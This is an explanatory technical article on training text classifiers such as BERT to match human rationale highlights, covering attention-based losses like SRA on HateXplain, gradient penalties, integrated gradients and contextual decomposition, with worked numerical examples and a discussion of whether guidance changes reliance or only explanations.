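# Training text classifiers on human rationales: does it improve their reasoning or only their explanations?

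## What does it mean to guide a classifier toward rationale tokens?

A text classifier is a program that sorts text into categories. One might mark film reviews as positive or negative, while another marks social media posts as hateful, offensive or normal. Developers usually train a classifier on texts that people have labelled, and the training algorithm has to find which words matter for the label. With rationale guidance, annotators also highlight the words that led them to the label, and an extra term in the training objective rewards the classifier for treating those words as the important ones.

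An annotator reads the one-line review "The plot is thin, but the romance was enchanting." The annotator labels it positive and highlights the last four words, which Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007), in *Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, showed their annotators as an example of a good highlight. The highlighted words are the rationale. The classifier receives the review as a sequence of tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. If every word and punctuation mark counts as one token, this review has eleven. The rationale mask assigns each token 1 if it is highlighted and 0 if not, so the mask for this review is 0 0 0 0 0 0 1 1 1 1 0.

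A zero in the mask means only that nobody highlighted the token. Zaidan and colleagues told their annotators to mark enough words to support the label convincingly, but not to try to mark every relevant word. In the example, "thin" gets a zero, although a reader who wants to know how good the film is would take it into account.

### Inside the classifier

Most recent work on rationale guidance uses BERT, a neural network that Google researchers trained on a large body of general text, or one of its relatives. The network turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, components called attention heads mix information from the other tokens into each token's vector. For each token, a head computes weights over all the tokens in the text. The weights sum to one, and tokens with larger weights contribute more information. BERT-base,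 a common version, has twelve layers with twelve heads each.

Before the first layer, the software puts an artificial token in front of the text, the CLS token (short for "classification"). It stands for no word. Its vector gathers information from the rest of the text on the way up, and after the last layer a small component called the classification head turns that vector into a prediction:

ŷ = argmax softmax(W · h_CLS + b)

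Here h_CLS is the final vector of the CLS token, and W and b are learned numbers that convert it into one score per label. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities, and the classifier predicts the label with the highest probability.

By the upper layers, the vector at the position of "enchanting" already contains information from "thin", "but" and all the other words. A large attention weight on that position therefore does not show that the word "enchanting" determined the prediction. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark for models that give rationales with their predictions, say this mixing of inputs is the likely reason attention weights often explain predictions badly.

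### The training objective

Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024), in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, write the objective in a general form that covers most of the methods in the field:

L = L_cls + λ · S(E(x), e)

The first term, L_cls, is the ordinary classification loss, which grows as the classifier gives less probability to the correct label. In the second term, E is an attribution method, which takes the classifier and a text x and scores each token. Each score is meant to show how much that token contributed to the prediction. S measures the distance between these scores and the rationale mask e, and this distance is the explanation loss. The guidance weight λ sets how much the explanation loss counts, and at λ = 0 the classifier trains on labels alone.

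An invented example shows how the second term, the explanation loss, is calculated. Attention weights sum to one, so Ferreira and colleagues rescale the mask to do the same, which gives each of the four highlighted tokens a target of 0.25. Suppose the classifier puts 0.1 on each of those four and spreads the remaining 0.6 over the other seven tokens. With the mean absolute error as S, the explanation loss is (4 × 0.15 + 0.6) / 11, or about 0.11. If training raises the four scores to 0.2 each, the loss falls to about 0.04. The calculation doesn't depend on the label or on whether the prediction was right.

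Values of λ from different papers are hard to compare because they depend on the units of S. Ferreira and colleagues tried values between 0.6 and 1.4. *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir and colleagues, 2025) used 10 with a different distance measure. *Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017) used 1,000 for most of its experiments, which brought its two loss terms to a similar size.

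The choice of E matters more. Training adjusts the network by following the slope of the loss, so E has to be differentiable. It also has to be quick to compute, since the algorithm recomputes it at every step. Attention weights meet both conditions, and so do gradients, which measure how the output would change if the input changed slightly. The method used in the loss is the guided attribution. Any other attribution method that a researcher applies to the finished classifier is non-guided, because training did not directly shape its results.

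Rationale guidance uses annotators' highlights only during training, as in *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025), which applies attention guidance to six datasets. At test time the classifier gets text without highlights, and its architecture lets it use every word. Other models first extract a few snippets and pass only those to the classifier, so words outside the snippets cannot affect the second step. Rationale guidance lacks that guarantee, but it doesn't change the architecture, and it can work when only some of the training texts have highlights.

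### Plausibility, faithfulness and reliance

An explanation is plausible if it agrees with what people highlighted or find convincing. Strout, Zhang and Mooney (2019), in *Do Human Rationales Improve Machine Explanations?*, measured plausibility by showing crowd workers two copies of a film review, each with three sentences highlighted by a different classifier, and asking which highlights better supported the label. The workers preferred the highlights from the classifier trained on rationales for 43% of the reviews and those from the classifier trained without them for 20%, and rated the rest equal. They were judging how well the sentences justified the label, and could not see what either classifier had used.

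Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model used to reach its prediction. Reliance is how much the prediction depends on given tokens, whatever any explanation shows. One can test reliance by deleting or replacing words and observing how the output changes.

Suppose a classifier learns from its training data that "but" predicts a positive label, because reviewers use the word when they concede a fault before praising a film. In a lower layer, the network copies this signal into the vector at the position of "enchanting". In the top layer, the CLS token attends heavily to that position, so a display of top-layer attention highlights "enchanting". This explanation is plausible to an annotator but unfaithful, because replacing "enchanting" with "tedious" leaves the prediction positive, while deleting "but" flips it. Ferreira and colleagues open their paper with a diagram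 of this possibility, which earlier work had not ruled out.

A faithful explanation of this classifier would highlight "but". The highlight would look absurd, and from it the developer could see that something had gone wrong. The explanation loss penalises that highlight anyway. Training can reduce the loss equally well by changing which words drive the prediction or by changing only the attribution scores while the prediction still depends on "but".

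### What would count as better reasoning

Ross and colleagues call a model "right for the right reasons" if the rules it has learned generalise well and conform to what experts know about the problem. They also state the assumption behind guidance, which is that *if* explanations faithfully describe a model's behaviour, then constraining the explanations should change the behaviour. Researchers can use their definition to test text classifiers in two ways.

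One test of guidance is whether the prediction depends more on the relevant words afterwards than it did before. The guided attribution alone cannot show this, because training optimised it to highlight those words. The evidence has to come from attributions that were not guided, or from altering the text and measuring how the prediction changes.

The other test is whether the classifier stays accurate when shortcuts fail. A shortcut, or spurious correlation, is a pattern that predicts the label in the training data but has nothing to do with the task. Ross and colleagues added one to images of handwritten digits by putting a small grey square in one corner of each image. The square's shade encoded the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. Their network reached 99.6% accuracy on the training images and 55% on the test images. Without the squares, it had scored 96%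 in testing. Shortcuts in text are rarely this clear-cut. Mathew, Saha and colleagues (2020), in *HateXplain*, point to classifiers that mark harmless comments as toxic because the comments mention a group that is often a target of abuse. Researchers also use out-of-domain data, meaning test texts for the same task from a different source, on the assumption that many shortcuts will not predict the label there.

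A classifier can pass only one of the two tests. An added loss term may steady training and improve results on new data without making the classifier rely more on the highlighted words. Another classifier may rely more on those words and still use a shortcut, because the shortcut can be among them. Of the three most common content words in HateXplain's hate speech rationales, two are slurs and the other is a spelling of "Muslims". A classifier that relies more on that word follows its annotators but may also wrongly flag more ordinary posts about Muslims.

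Even perfect agreement on which words are relevant would not guarantee agreement on what they mean together, because a highlight shows which words matter but not how they combine. In "the romance was never enchanting", an annotator would highlight both "never" and "enchanting", and the mask would give each a 1 without recording that "never" reverses "enchanting". In a trial by Zaidan and colleagues, where two annotators had to choose the label as well as the highlights, four passages that one marked as support for a positive label overlapped with passages the other marked as support for a negative one. One was a sentence that granted the film had numerous flaws and then said it all came together. Mathew and colleagues show a similar problem in a BERT classifier, which gave weight to several of the words that annotators had highlighted in a hateful post but still labeled it offensive instead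 of hateful.

### How the idea developed

Zaidan and colleagues introduced rationales in 2007 to save on training data. A classifier that sees only labels has to work out which of thousands of words deserve the credit, and a highlight narrows the search. They used a support vector machine, a simpler kind of classifier that scores a text by a weighted sum of its words. For each highlight in a review x, they made a copy v with the highlighted phrase removed, and added the constraint

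(w · x − w · v) · y ≥ μ

where w holds the word weights, y is +1 or −1 for the label, and μ is a margin. In words, the classifier should be less sure of the label once the evidence is gone. (The constraint was soft, so the algorithm could violate it at a cost.) With 1,600 training reviews, accuracy rose from 88.5% to 92.2%, and highlights on half of the reviews already gave 91.7%. The surrounding text mattered too. A classifier trained on the highlighted phrases alone did worse than one trained on reviews with those phrases cut out.

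In *Rationale-Augmented Convolutional Neural Networks for Text Classification*, Zhang, Marshall and Wallace (2016) applied the idea to neural networks, which they say had not been done before. Their model estimates how likely each sentence is to be a rationale and scales that sentence's contribution to the document accordingly. They described this as a supervised form of attention and offered the heavily weighted sentences as explanations. A year later, Ross and colleagues addressed models that are accurate for bad reasons by penalising large gradients on parts of the input that an annotator had marked as irrelevant.

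HateXplain (AAAI 2021) contains about 20,000 social media posts, with highlights for the roughly 11,400 that annotators labelled hateful or offensive. Mathew and colleagues trained BERT's attention to match those highlights and reported that models trained on rationales showed less unintended bias against the targeted groups. Eilertsen and colleagues continued this work in 2025 with English and Portuguese posts. *Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection with Moral Rationales* (2026) extends their method to highlights that mark moral categories such as harm and fairness, and *Disagreeing Rationales* (2026) retrains several of these classifiers to study what happens when annotators disagree.

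Over these years, the highlights came to constrain predictions less directly. The 2007 constraint acts on the classifier's score, so satisfying it is a form of reliance on the highlighted words. The 2016 model processes each sentence separately before weighting it, so a low weight reduces that sentence's influence. Attention in BERT acts on vectors that already mix information from the whole text, so a low weight on a word may not reduce that word's influence. Over the same period, researchers went from promising accuracy with less data to also promising trustworthy explanations, robustness and fairness. Success on one of these is weak evidence for the others.

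### The datasets

A handful of datasets recur throughout this literature.

| Dataset | Size | Task | Form of rationale | Described by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HateXplain | 20,148 English posts from Twitter and Gab | Hateful, offensive or normal | Words and phrases highlighted by two or three annotators per post; none for normal posts | Mathew and colleagues |
| HateBRXplain | 7,000 Portuguese texts | Two classes: hate speech or not | Annotators' highlights, converted to a mask | Eilertsen and colleagues |
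| SST | 9,613 sentences from film reviews, about 25 tokens each | Positive or negative | Masks derived by a heuristic | Ferreira and colleagues |
| Movies | 2,000 film reviews, about 774 tokens each | Positive or negative | Highlighted phrases | DeYoung and colleagues |
| IMDb | 5,000 film reviews, sampled for testing | Positive or negative | None | Ferreira and colleagues |

Zaidan and colleagues highlighted the reviews in Movies in 2007, and DeYoung and colleagues later added more exhaustive highlights for the test reviews. IMDb has no rationales, so it can be used to test whether a guided classifier labels new reviews correctly but not whether its explanations match anyone's highlights. In HateXplain, annotators marked an average of about five and a half tokens per hateful or offensive post, while the average post in the whole dataset has 23. The SST masks need some caution because a rule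 produced them. Ferreira and colleagues train on these masks and then test on Movies and IMDb, so in their experiments "human rationale" refers to a person's highlights only in part of the testing.

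## How is attention trained to match human rationales?

Supervised Rational Attention (SRA), which Eilertsen and colleagues presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, is a good example to work through in full because it guides only one attention head. Other methods differ in how they turn highlights into a target for attention, how they measure the distance between attention and that target, and which heads they guide.

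### From highlights to a mask

HateXplain annotators often highlighted different words in the same post, so SRA merges their highlights by vote. The rationale mask includes a token if at least half of the annotators who supplied highlights selected it. That takes two votes when three annotators supplied highlights but only one when two did, so with two annotators the mask includes every token that either of them marked.

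*Exploring Hate Speech Detection with HateXplain and BERT* (2022) tried two alternatives to averaging the annotators' marks. A "conservative" rule keeps a word only if all annotators marked it, and a "lenient" rule keeps it if any did. Both gave better explanation scores than averaging, but only the conservative rule also raised accuracy.

Annotators highlight words, but BERT's tokenizer splits rarer words into pieces. Where highlights come as stretches of characters, SRA uses the tokenizer's offset mapping, a record of which characters each token covers. Suppose an annotator highlights "unwatchable" and the tokenizer splits it into "un", "watch" and "able". All three tokens get a 1, so a rare word can take up more of the mask than a common one. The software then cuts or pads the mask to the length of the network's input, which is at most 128 tokens for the English posts and 512 for the Portuguese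 ones. (Padding consists of filler tokens that make all the texts in a batch equally long.)

### Extracting attention from the CLS token

The weights from one attention head form a square table, with a row for each token that attends and a column for each token it attends to. SRA takes the row of the CLS token, whose vector the classification head uses. The weight on token i in that row is

a_i = exp(q · k_i / √d) / Σ_j exp(q · k_j / √d)

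Here q is the query vector that the head computes from the CLS token, k_i is the key vector that it computes from token i, and d is the number of entries in each vector. A token gets a large weight if its key matches the query well. Training can therefore move attention by changing the parameters that produce the queries and keys.

BERT-base has 144 heads in total, so it produces 144 such rows for every text. SRA guides one of them, from layer 8, head 7. Eilertsen and colleagues count from zero, which makes this the ninth layer, with three more above it. They normalise the row so that padding does not count:

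â_i = a_i / (Σ_j m_j a_j + ε)

m_j is 1 for a real token and 0 for padding, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The CLS token stays in the list, although annotators cannot highlight it. In one Portuguese sentence, a classifier without guidance put 0.633 of its attention on CLS. One effect of guidance is therefore to move attention from special tokens to words.

### The loss and the update

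SRA's explanation loss is the mean squared error between the normalised attention and the rationale mask r:

L_expl = (1 / Σ_i m_i) · Σ_i m_i (â_i − r_i)²

The training objective adds this to the classification loss with a guidance weight α of 10:

L = L_cls + α · 1[y > 0] · 1[Σ_i r_i > 0] · L_expl

Each bracketed term equals 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise. Normal posts have the label y = 0, offensive posts y = 1 and hateful posts y = 2. The explanation loss therefore applies only to offensive or hateful posts that have a rationale. The classifier learns from all other posts only through their labels.

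For each batch of 16 English posts, the training algorithm computes the total loss and adjusts the network's weights slightly to reduce it. Eilertsen and colleagues make five passes through the data and keep the version with the best validation score. At test time, the tokens with the most attention in the guided head serve as the explanation.

The explanation loss compares the highlights with the attention in layer 8, head 7. It adjusts what that attention depends on, which is the head's own queries and keys and all the layers below. It has no direct effect on the other heads in layer 8 or on anything above them.

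Normal posts carry no explanation loss, so training doesn't teach the guided head to behave differently on them. Eilertsen and colleagues describe a harmless post containing a reclaimed slur, which the tokenizer splits in two. The guided head put 0.665 and 0.328 of its attention on the two pieces, over 99% in total, and the classifier correctly predicted "normal". They present this as a sign that guidance helps the model treat identity terms in context. But the slur would usually count as evidence against the "normal" label, so a moderator who saw it highlighted would not learn why the classifier labeled the post normal.

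### A worked example

In an invented example, a person highlights "hate" and "awful" in the sentence "I hate this awful film", so the mask is (0, 1, 0, 1, 0). The guided head gives the five words attention of (0.30, 0.20, 0.20, 0.10, 0.20). Special tokens are left out for simplicity.

SRA's loss squares the gap between attention and mask for each word and takes the average:

(0.09 + 0.64 + 0.04 + 0.81 + 0.04) / 5 = 0.324

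This loss can never reach zero. Attention sums to 1, while the mask sums to 2, so the two highlighted words cannot both reach their target. The loss is lowest, at 0.10, when the head gives each of them 0.5. With k highlighted tokens out of n, the minimum is (k − 1)² / (k · n). Training still pushes attention toward an even split over the highlighted words. But the size of SRA's loss is a poor measure of how well attention fits the highlights, since a text with many highlighted words has a high loss even when the fit is as good as possible.

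Most other methods avoid this by rescaling the mask to sum to 1, so the target is d_i = r_i / Σ_j r_j, or (0, 0.5, 0, 0.5, 0) in the example. *ER-Test* (Joshi, Chan et al., 2022) compares several distance functions for rationale guidance, and *BERT, are you paying attention?* (Herrewijnen, Nguyen et al., 2026) adds another, attention mass. In the table, M is the largest attention weight on any unhighlighted token.

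| Explanation loss | Formula | Value in the example | Lowest possible value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error, 0/1 mask (SRA) | (1/n) Σ (a_i − r_i)² | 0.324 | 0.10 |
| Mean squared error, rescaled mask | (1/n) Σ (a_i − d_i)² | 0.084 | 0 |
| Mean absolute error, rescaled mask | (1/n) Σ ∣a_i − d_i∣ | 0.28 | 0 |
| KL divergence, rescaled mask | Σ d_i log(d_i / a_i) | 1.26 | 0 |
| Order loss | Σ (min(a_i / M − 1, 0))² over highlighted tokens | 0.56 | 0 |
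| Attention mass | (1/n) Σ a_i over unhighlighted tokens | 0.14 | 0 |

### What each loss rewards

**Mean squared error** falls most when the largest gaps shrink. In SRA's version, these gaps are nearly always on the highlighted words, which contribute 1.45 of the 1.62 in the sum above.

**Mean absolute error** falls by the same amount for each bit of attention moved to the right place. In the example, 70% of the attention is on unhighlighted words, and moving one percentage point of it to "awful" lowers the loss equally whether it comes from "I" or "film".

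**KL divergence** (short for Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Tokens with a target of zero drop out of the sum, so unhighlighted words matter only through the attention they take away from the others. The loss grows without limit as the attention on any highlighted word approaches zero, so it strongly rewards covering the whole highlight. Mathew and colleagues use cross-entropy, which differs from KL divergence only by a constant for each text and therefore trains the network in the same way. (Joshi and colleagues divide KL divergence by the number of tokens, which would make it 0.25 here.)

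**Attention mass** rewards moving attention from unhighlighted words to highlighted ones, regardless of how it is split among them. A head that put all its attention on "hate" and none on "awful" would get a perfect score, but its KL divergence would be infinite. Herrewijnen and colleagues adapted this loss from *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, a 2020 paper by Pruthi and colleagues.

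**Order loss** penalizes attention only when an unhighlighted word receives more than a highlighted one. If all five words had attention of 0.20, the loss would be zero, even though 60% of the attention would be on unhighlighted words. Joshi and colleagues consider this looser requirement useful when some highlights are wrong.

None of these losses is clearly the best. Herrewijnen and colleagues compared five explanation losses on four datasets and found that none was best overall, though order loss kept DeBERTa, a newer relative of BERT, from training properly. *Supervising Model Attention with Human Explanations for Robust Natural Language Inference* (Stacey, Belinkov and Rei, 2021) reports better results with squared error than with KL divergence. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

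### Binary or soft targets

Mathew and colleagues average the annotators' masks, so a word that one annotator in three highlighted gets 0.33. This preserves the difference between a word that two annotators marked and a word that all three marked, which a majority vote would discard. They then apply a softmax to make the target sum to 1.

The softmax can put most of the target attention on words that people did not highlight. In an example from Herrewijnen and colleagues, only "hate" is highlighted in "I hate this movie". The softmax gives "hate" a target of 0.475 and each of the other three words 0.175, for a total of 0.525. The problem is worse in longer texts. The film reviews that Herrewijnen and colleagues use for training have an average of 489 tokens, of which 33 are highlighted. On these averages, a plain softmax would leave about 84% of the target on unhighlighted tokens, so a classifier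 could match the target well while hardly favouring the highlighted ones. Mathew and colleagues address this by adding a temperature, a setting chosen on validation data that controls how sharply the softmax separates high values from low ones.

SRA switches the loss off for normal posts, but they give every token in a normal post the same target, one divided by the length of the post. Guided attention should then be concentrated in hateful posts and flat in normal ones, so the target contains information about the label as well as the evidence for it.

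*Disagreeing Rationales* compares SRA trained on majority masks with versions trained on soft labels and soft rationales. Its overall conclusion favours softer targets, but the results for SRA are mixed. One measure is Token F1, the overlap between the tokens an explanation selects and those in the annotators' mask, where 1 is a perfect match. On the English posts, the version trained with KL divergence on soft targets scored 0.681, against 0.651 for the majority mask. On the Portuguese posts, it scored 0.655, against 0.745. A soft version trained with cross-entropy did far worse in both languages. These comparisons can't isolate the effect of soft rationales, because they change the labels and rationales together and the paper uses a single random seed for its new versions. Token F1 also favours majority masks to some extent, because it tests explanations against the same kind of mask.

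### Which heads and layers?

Researchers disagree about where in the network to apply the loss. Herrewijnen and colleagues found papers that guide every head in every layer, some heads in each layer, or only the final layer. Their own method averages the CLS attention over all twelve heads of the final layer.

Averaging lets the heads differ widely. An average of 0.25 on a word can come from twelve heads that each give it 0.25, or from three that give it all their attention and nine that give it none. Stacey and colleagues instead applied the loss to each chosen head separately. They first guided the heads of the final layer one at a time to see which helped most, then compared guiding the best one, three, six, nine or all twelve. Three worked best for BERT. They reason that heads have different roles, and that guiding only some of them lets the others keep theirs.

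They also found that guiding the final layer worked better than guiding earlier ones, but Eilertsen and colleagues found little difference between layers. When they applied SRA to each layer from 6 to 11, averaged over heads, the classifier's F1 score (a measure of how well it assigns the labels) stayed between 0.67 and 0.69 and Token F1 between 0.64 and 0.65. Guiding each of the twelve heads in layer 8 in turn also made almost no difference. They take this as evidence that the method is robust, but one would also expect these results if almost any head can learn to attend to the highlighted words, regardless of how the rest of the network uses them.

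*Disagreeing Rationales* also tests a version that averages attention over the rows of all tokens instead of using only the CLS row, so a word scores highly if the whole text attends to it. This version did better on the English posts, while the CLS row did better on the Portuguese ones.

### Setting the guidance weight

The best guidance weight depends on the size of the explanation loss, which varies greatly with the formula and the length of the text. If a head spreads its attention evenly over n tokens, k of which are highlighted, the mean squared error against a rescaled mask is (1/n)(1/k − 1/n) and the KL divergence is log(n/k). For an SST sentence with 22 tokens, ten of them highlighted, these are about 0.0025 and 0.79 (author's own calculations, here and below). For a film review with 489 tokens, 33 of them highlighted, they are about 0.00006 and 2.7. The squared error is over forty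 times smaller for the longer text, while the KL divergence is more than three times larger. A weight that works for one formula and text length may have almost no effect with another, or may make the explanation loss far outweigh the classification loss.

Herrewijnen and colleagues deal with this by measuring both losses on an untrained network and dividing the classification loss by the explanation loss. They multiply the explanation loss by the result, so that a guidance weight (λ) of 1 gives both terms equal importance at the start of training. For BERT on film reviews, this multiplier was about 750 for KL divergence and about 54 million for mean squared error. Papers that leave λ at 1 without such a correction may therefore be testing very weak guidance.

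The best weight still varied after the correction. With mean squared error on film reviews, it fell from 61 for 100 training reviews to 0.1 for the full set of 1,472. With KL divergence, it fell and then rose, ending at 11. Each search had only 20 trials and also tuned the learning rate, so the individual values are noisy.

SRA can use a weight α as low as 10 because its 0/1 mask keeps the loss large. For a post of 23 tokens with six highlighted, evenly spread attention gives a loss of about 0.24, or 2.4 after multiplying by α. By comparison, a classifier that gives each of the three labels equal probability has a classification loss of 1.1. Better attention can reduce the 2.4 by only about 0.6, however, because training cannot remove the other three quarters.

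Eilertsen and colleagues tested values of α from 0 to 100 on the English posts. The correlation between attention and the highlights rose from −0.08 without guidance to 0.48 at an α of only 0.05, then more slowly to 0.62 at 10 and 0.65 at 100. Over the same range, the classifier's F1 score stayed between 0.67 and 0.69, with no clear trend. They view this favorably because the explanations improve with almost no loss in classification performance. But it also means that this head's attention can change almost completely while the classifier performs about as well as before.

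### What the loss leaves free

This is possible partly because SRA guides only one of BERT's 144 CLS attention rows. The other eleven heads in layer 8 and the 36 heads in the three layers above can still bring the CLS token information from any word in the text. BERT also adds each layer's input to its output, so information the CLS token collected in lower layers can pass through the guided layer.

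Guiding every head in the top layer closes some of these routes. No later layer can then undo the attention pattern, and the CLS token can draw new information only from the positions that the loss favours. But the vectors at those positions already mix information from the whole text, and the CLS token has already passed through eleven unguided layers. The film review classifier that relied on "but" could therefore still do so.

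Stacey and colleagues also tried a design that makes the guided weights harder to bypass. They put a new attention layer on top of BERT and trained its weights to match the highlights. The prediction comes from a weighted sum of the token vectors, c = Σ a_i h_i, where h_i is the final vector of token i. A token with a weight of zero adds nothing to this sum, so the model can't use the CLS token to bypass the guided weights. However, each token's vector still contains information from other words. Another way to try to cover more of the network is to guide attention rollout, which combines the attention of all layers into one score per token.

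An example from Eilertsen and colleagues shows how hard it is to judge the result from attention alone. A hateful post compares letting refugees into a country to letting rabid foxes into a chicken coop. Without guidance, BERT spread its attention over neutral words. With SRA, the guided head focused on the words of the metaphor that annotators had highlighted, and the predicted probability of hate speech rose from 7% to 39%. Both versions still misclassified the post as "offensive". The higher probability may mean that the guided classifier made more use of the metaphor, but the two networks were trained separately and could differ in many other ways.

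## How are gradients and other attribution scores trained to match rationales?

Attention weights describe one step inside the network, while a gradient measures how much the prediction would change if an input changed slightly, counting every path through the layers. Ross and colleagues based an explanation loss on gradients in 2017, and later researchers used other scores in the same kind of loss.

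### What an input gradient measures

Take an invented classifier with only two inputs. The first, x₁, is 1 if a film review contains "enchanting", and the second, x₂, is 1 if it contains "but". The classifier adds up z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and converts the sum into the probability of a positive label, p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). The input gradient has one entry for each input:

∂p/∂x_i = p(1 − p) · w_i

Suppose the classifier has learned the weights w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 2, so it relies mostly on the shortcut "but". For a review with both words, z is 3 and p is 0.953. The gradient is 0.045 for "enchanting" and 0.090 for "but", which correctly ranks "but" as twice as important.

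Both values are small, even though deleting "but" would lower the probability to 0.73. The classifier is so confident that a slight change in either input barely changes the probability. At p = 0.5, the gradient for "but" would be 0.5. Ross and colleagues acknowledge that gradients can be close to zero when an input is far from the decision boundary, where the classifier switches from one label to another.

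### The gradient penalty

An explanation loss could make gradients large on relevant inputs or small on irrelevant ones. Ross and colleagues chose to shrink the irrelevant ones. A relevant input can properly have a small gradient if the prediction is confident, and nobody knows in advance how large its gradient should be. Leaving out an ordinary penalty on large weights, their objective for one text is

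L = L_cls + λ · Σ_d (A_d · ∂/∂x_d Σ_k log ŷ_k)²

A_d is 1 if an annotator marked input d as irrelevant and 0 otherwise, so A is the reverse of a rationale mask. ŷ_k is the predicted probability of label k. Ross and colleagues used log-probabilities because they worked best in practice, and summed over all labels because this made the results slightly more stable.

With two labels, the derivative inside the brackets is (1 − 2p) · w_d. If an annotator marks "but" as irrelevant, the penalty for the example review is (−0.905 × 2)², or 3.28. A second classifier, with w₁ = 3 and w₂ = 0, ignores "but", so its penalty is zero. It gives this review the same probability of 0.953 and therefore has the same classification loss of 0.049. Training on this review's label alone would therefore not favour either classifier, but adding the penalty favours the second.

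With λ = 1 and a step size of 0.1, one training step on this review lowers w₂ from 2 to 1.61. It also lowers w₁ from 1 to 0.94, although nobody marked "enchanting" as irrelevant, because the penalty also shrinks as the classifier becomes less confident. At p = 0.5, the penalty is zero for any w₂. As w₂ approaches zero, this side effect fades and the classification loss can raise w₁ again.

A very large λ makes the classification loss negligible, and Ross and colleagues found that their network then did no better than random guessing. They advise against choosing λ by validation accuracy because the validation texts usually contain the same shortcut as the training texts. Instead, they raise λ until the two loss terms are roughly equal, and they report that being off by a factor of ten makes little difference.

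In their experiment with handwritten digits, penalising gradients on the grey squares restored test accuracy to the level the same network reached on ordinary digits. This is a favourable case because the annotator knows exactly where the shortcut is and can mark it without including any of the digit.

### Differentiating through a gradient

In an ordinary training step, the software runs the text forward through the network to get a prediction, then works backward to find how each weight affects the loss. A gradient penalty adds a derivative to the loss, so the software must differentiate that derivative with respect to the weights. In the two-input example, this means differentiating (1 − 2p) · w₂ with respect to w₁ and w₂. In a deep network, it means a second backward calculation through every layer, and the software must keep the first one's intermediate results in memory.

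Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretations are Useful*, measured how much time and memory the gradient penalty adds when training a small digit classifier. It raised the time per pass through the data from 4.7 to 11.2 seconds and peak memory from 27 to 46 megabytes. When they used the penalty on a larger network for skin cancer images, memory limits forced them to use batches of only 16 images.

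### Rewarding highlighted words

Applying the penalty of Ross and colleagues to text requires deciding which words are irrelevant. Ghaeini, Fern and colleagues (2019) argue in *Saliency Learning* that this is often unrealistic, even for very common words such as "the". A rationale mask doesn't identify the irrelevant words either, because annotators leave some relevant words, such as "thin", unhighlighted.

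Ghaeini and colleagues therefore apply their loss only to highlighted words:

L_expl = Σ_i max(0, −r_i · g_i), where g_i = Σ_j ∂f/∂x_ij

Here r_i is the rationale mask, f is the model's output for the label, and x_ij is entry j in the vector of word i. The loss is positive only when a highlighted word has a negative gradient, so a gradient just above zero gives the same zero loss as a large one.

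This makes it a weak constraint. The first classifier above relies mostly on "but", yet it already satisfies the constraint because "enchanting" has a gradient of 0.045. The penalty of Ross and colleagues instead discourages reliance on "but" without requiring any on "enchanting", so a classifier that ignored both words would satisfy it completely.

Ghaeini and colleagues tested their loss with simulated rationales. In one task, the model decided whether a sentence mentioned an event, and the rationales were the words that named the event, such as "attack". On one dataset, the share of these words with a positive gradient rose from 62% to 99%. Deleting these words cut the number of events the model detected by 41%, compared with 33% for a model trained without the loss. On the other three datasets, the gap was between one and four percentage points. The model's reliance on the marked words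 increased, but much less than the near-perfect share of positive gradients would suggest.

### Input×Gradient and integrated gradients

A neural network represents each input word as a vector with hundreds of entries, which mean little individually. Ghaeini and colleagues sum the gradients with respect to these entries, which measures the effect of increasing all of them by the same small amount. That change does not correspond to removing or replacing the word.

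**Input×Gradient** multiplies each entry of a word's vector by its gradient and sums the results, so the score of word i is Σ_j x_ij · ∂f/∂x_ij. This roughly estimates how much the output would drop if the word's vector shrank to zero. Ferreira and colleagues train these scores to match the 0/1 rationale mask. Every token has a target, so the loss rewards high scores on highlighted words and penalises them elsewhere.

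Input×Gradient still gives low scores when the classifier is confident. In the two-input example, the scores are 0.045 and 0.090, as before. **Integrated gradients** address this by averaging the gradient as the input moves gradually from an uninformative starting point, called the baseline, to its real value. The method then multiplies this average by the total change in the input. With a baseline of (0, 0), where p is 0.5, the scores are 0.151 for "enchanting" and 0.302 for "but". They add up to 0.453, which equals the rise in p from the baseline.

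Liu and Avci (2019), in *Incorporating Priors with Feature Attribution on Text Classification*, trained attribution scores toward target values for a list of words. To stop a classifier of Wikipedia comments from treating identity terms as toxic, they gave terms such as "gay" a target of 0 and set no target for other words. The predicted toxicity of "I am gay" fell from 0.915 to 0.141, and overall accuracy rose from 95.5% to 95.8%. Liu and Avci acknowledge that the classifier also learns to disregard an identity term when someone uses it as an insult.

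A second experiment set an attribution target of 1 for each word on a list of toxic words. This helped when the classifier was trained on only 1% or 5% of the data, but the benefit shrank with more data because the classifier learned to use those words anyway. A word list takes less work to make than highlights in thousands of texts, but it gives a word the same target in every context.

The averaging slows training. With 50 steps between the baseline and the input, training took 30 minutes instead of one, and with ten steps it took six. To reduce computation, Liu and Avci also let only the classification loss directly adjust the word vectors.

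### Contextual decomposition and perturbation

Rieger and colleagues avoid the second derivative by using **contextual decomposition**. The user chooses a word or group of words, and the method splits each layer's output into a part from that group, β, and a part from everything else, γ. At the last layer, β + γ equals the network's score for the label before conversion to a probability. In the two-input example, β is 1 for "enchanting" and 2 for "but". The explanation loss is the absolute difference between β (after a softmax) and a target that the user sets.

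Because β can describe a group of words, a user could in principle set a target for the phrase "never enchanting" as a whole. A rationale mask cannot express such a target.

Rieger and colleagues tested the method on film reviews by planting the word "text" in every positive training sentence and "video" in every negative one. Adding an explanation loss that pushed the contribution of the planted words to zero raised accuracy on normal test sentences from 57% to 75%.

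They describe their method as often far faster than gradient-based ones, but on the digit classifier they measured 17.1 seconds per pass and 68 megabytes, both more than the gradient penalty required. They report that the method becomes more efficient when developers freeze a network's early layers and train only the last few.

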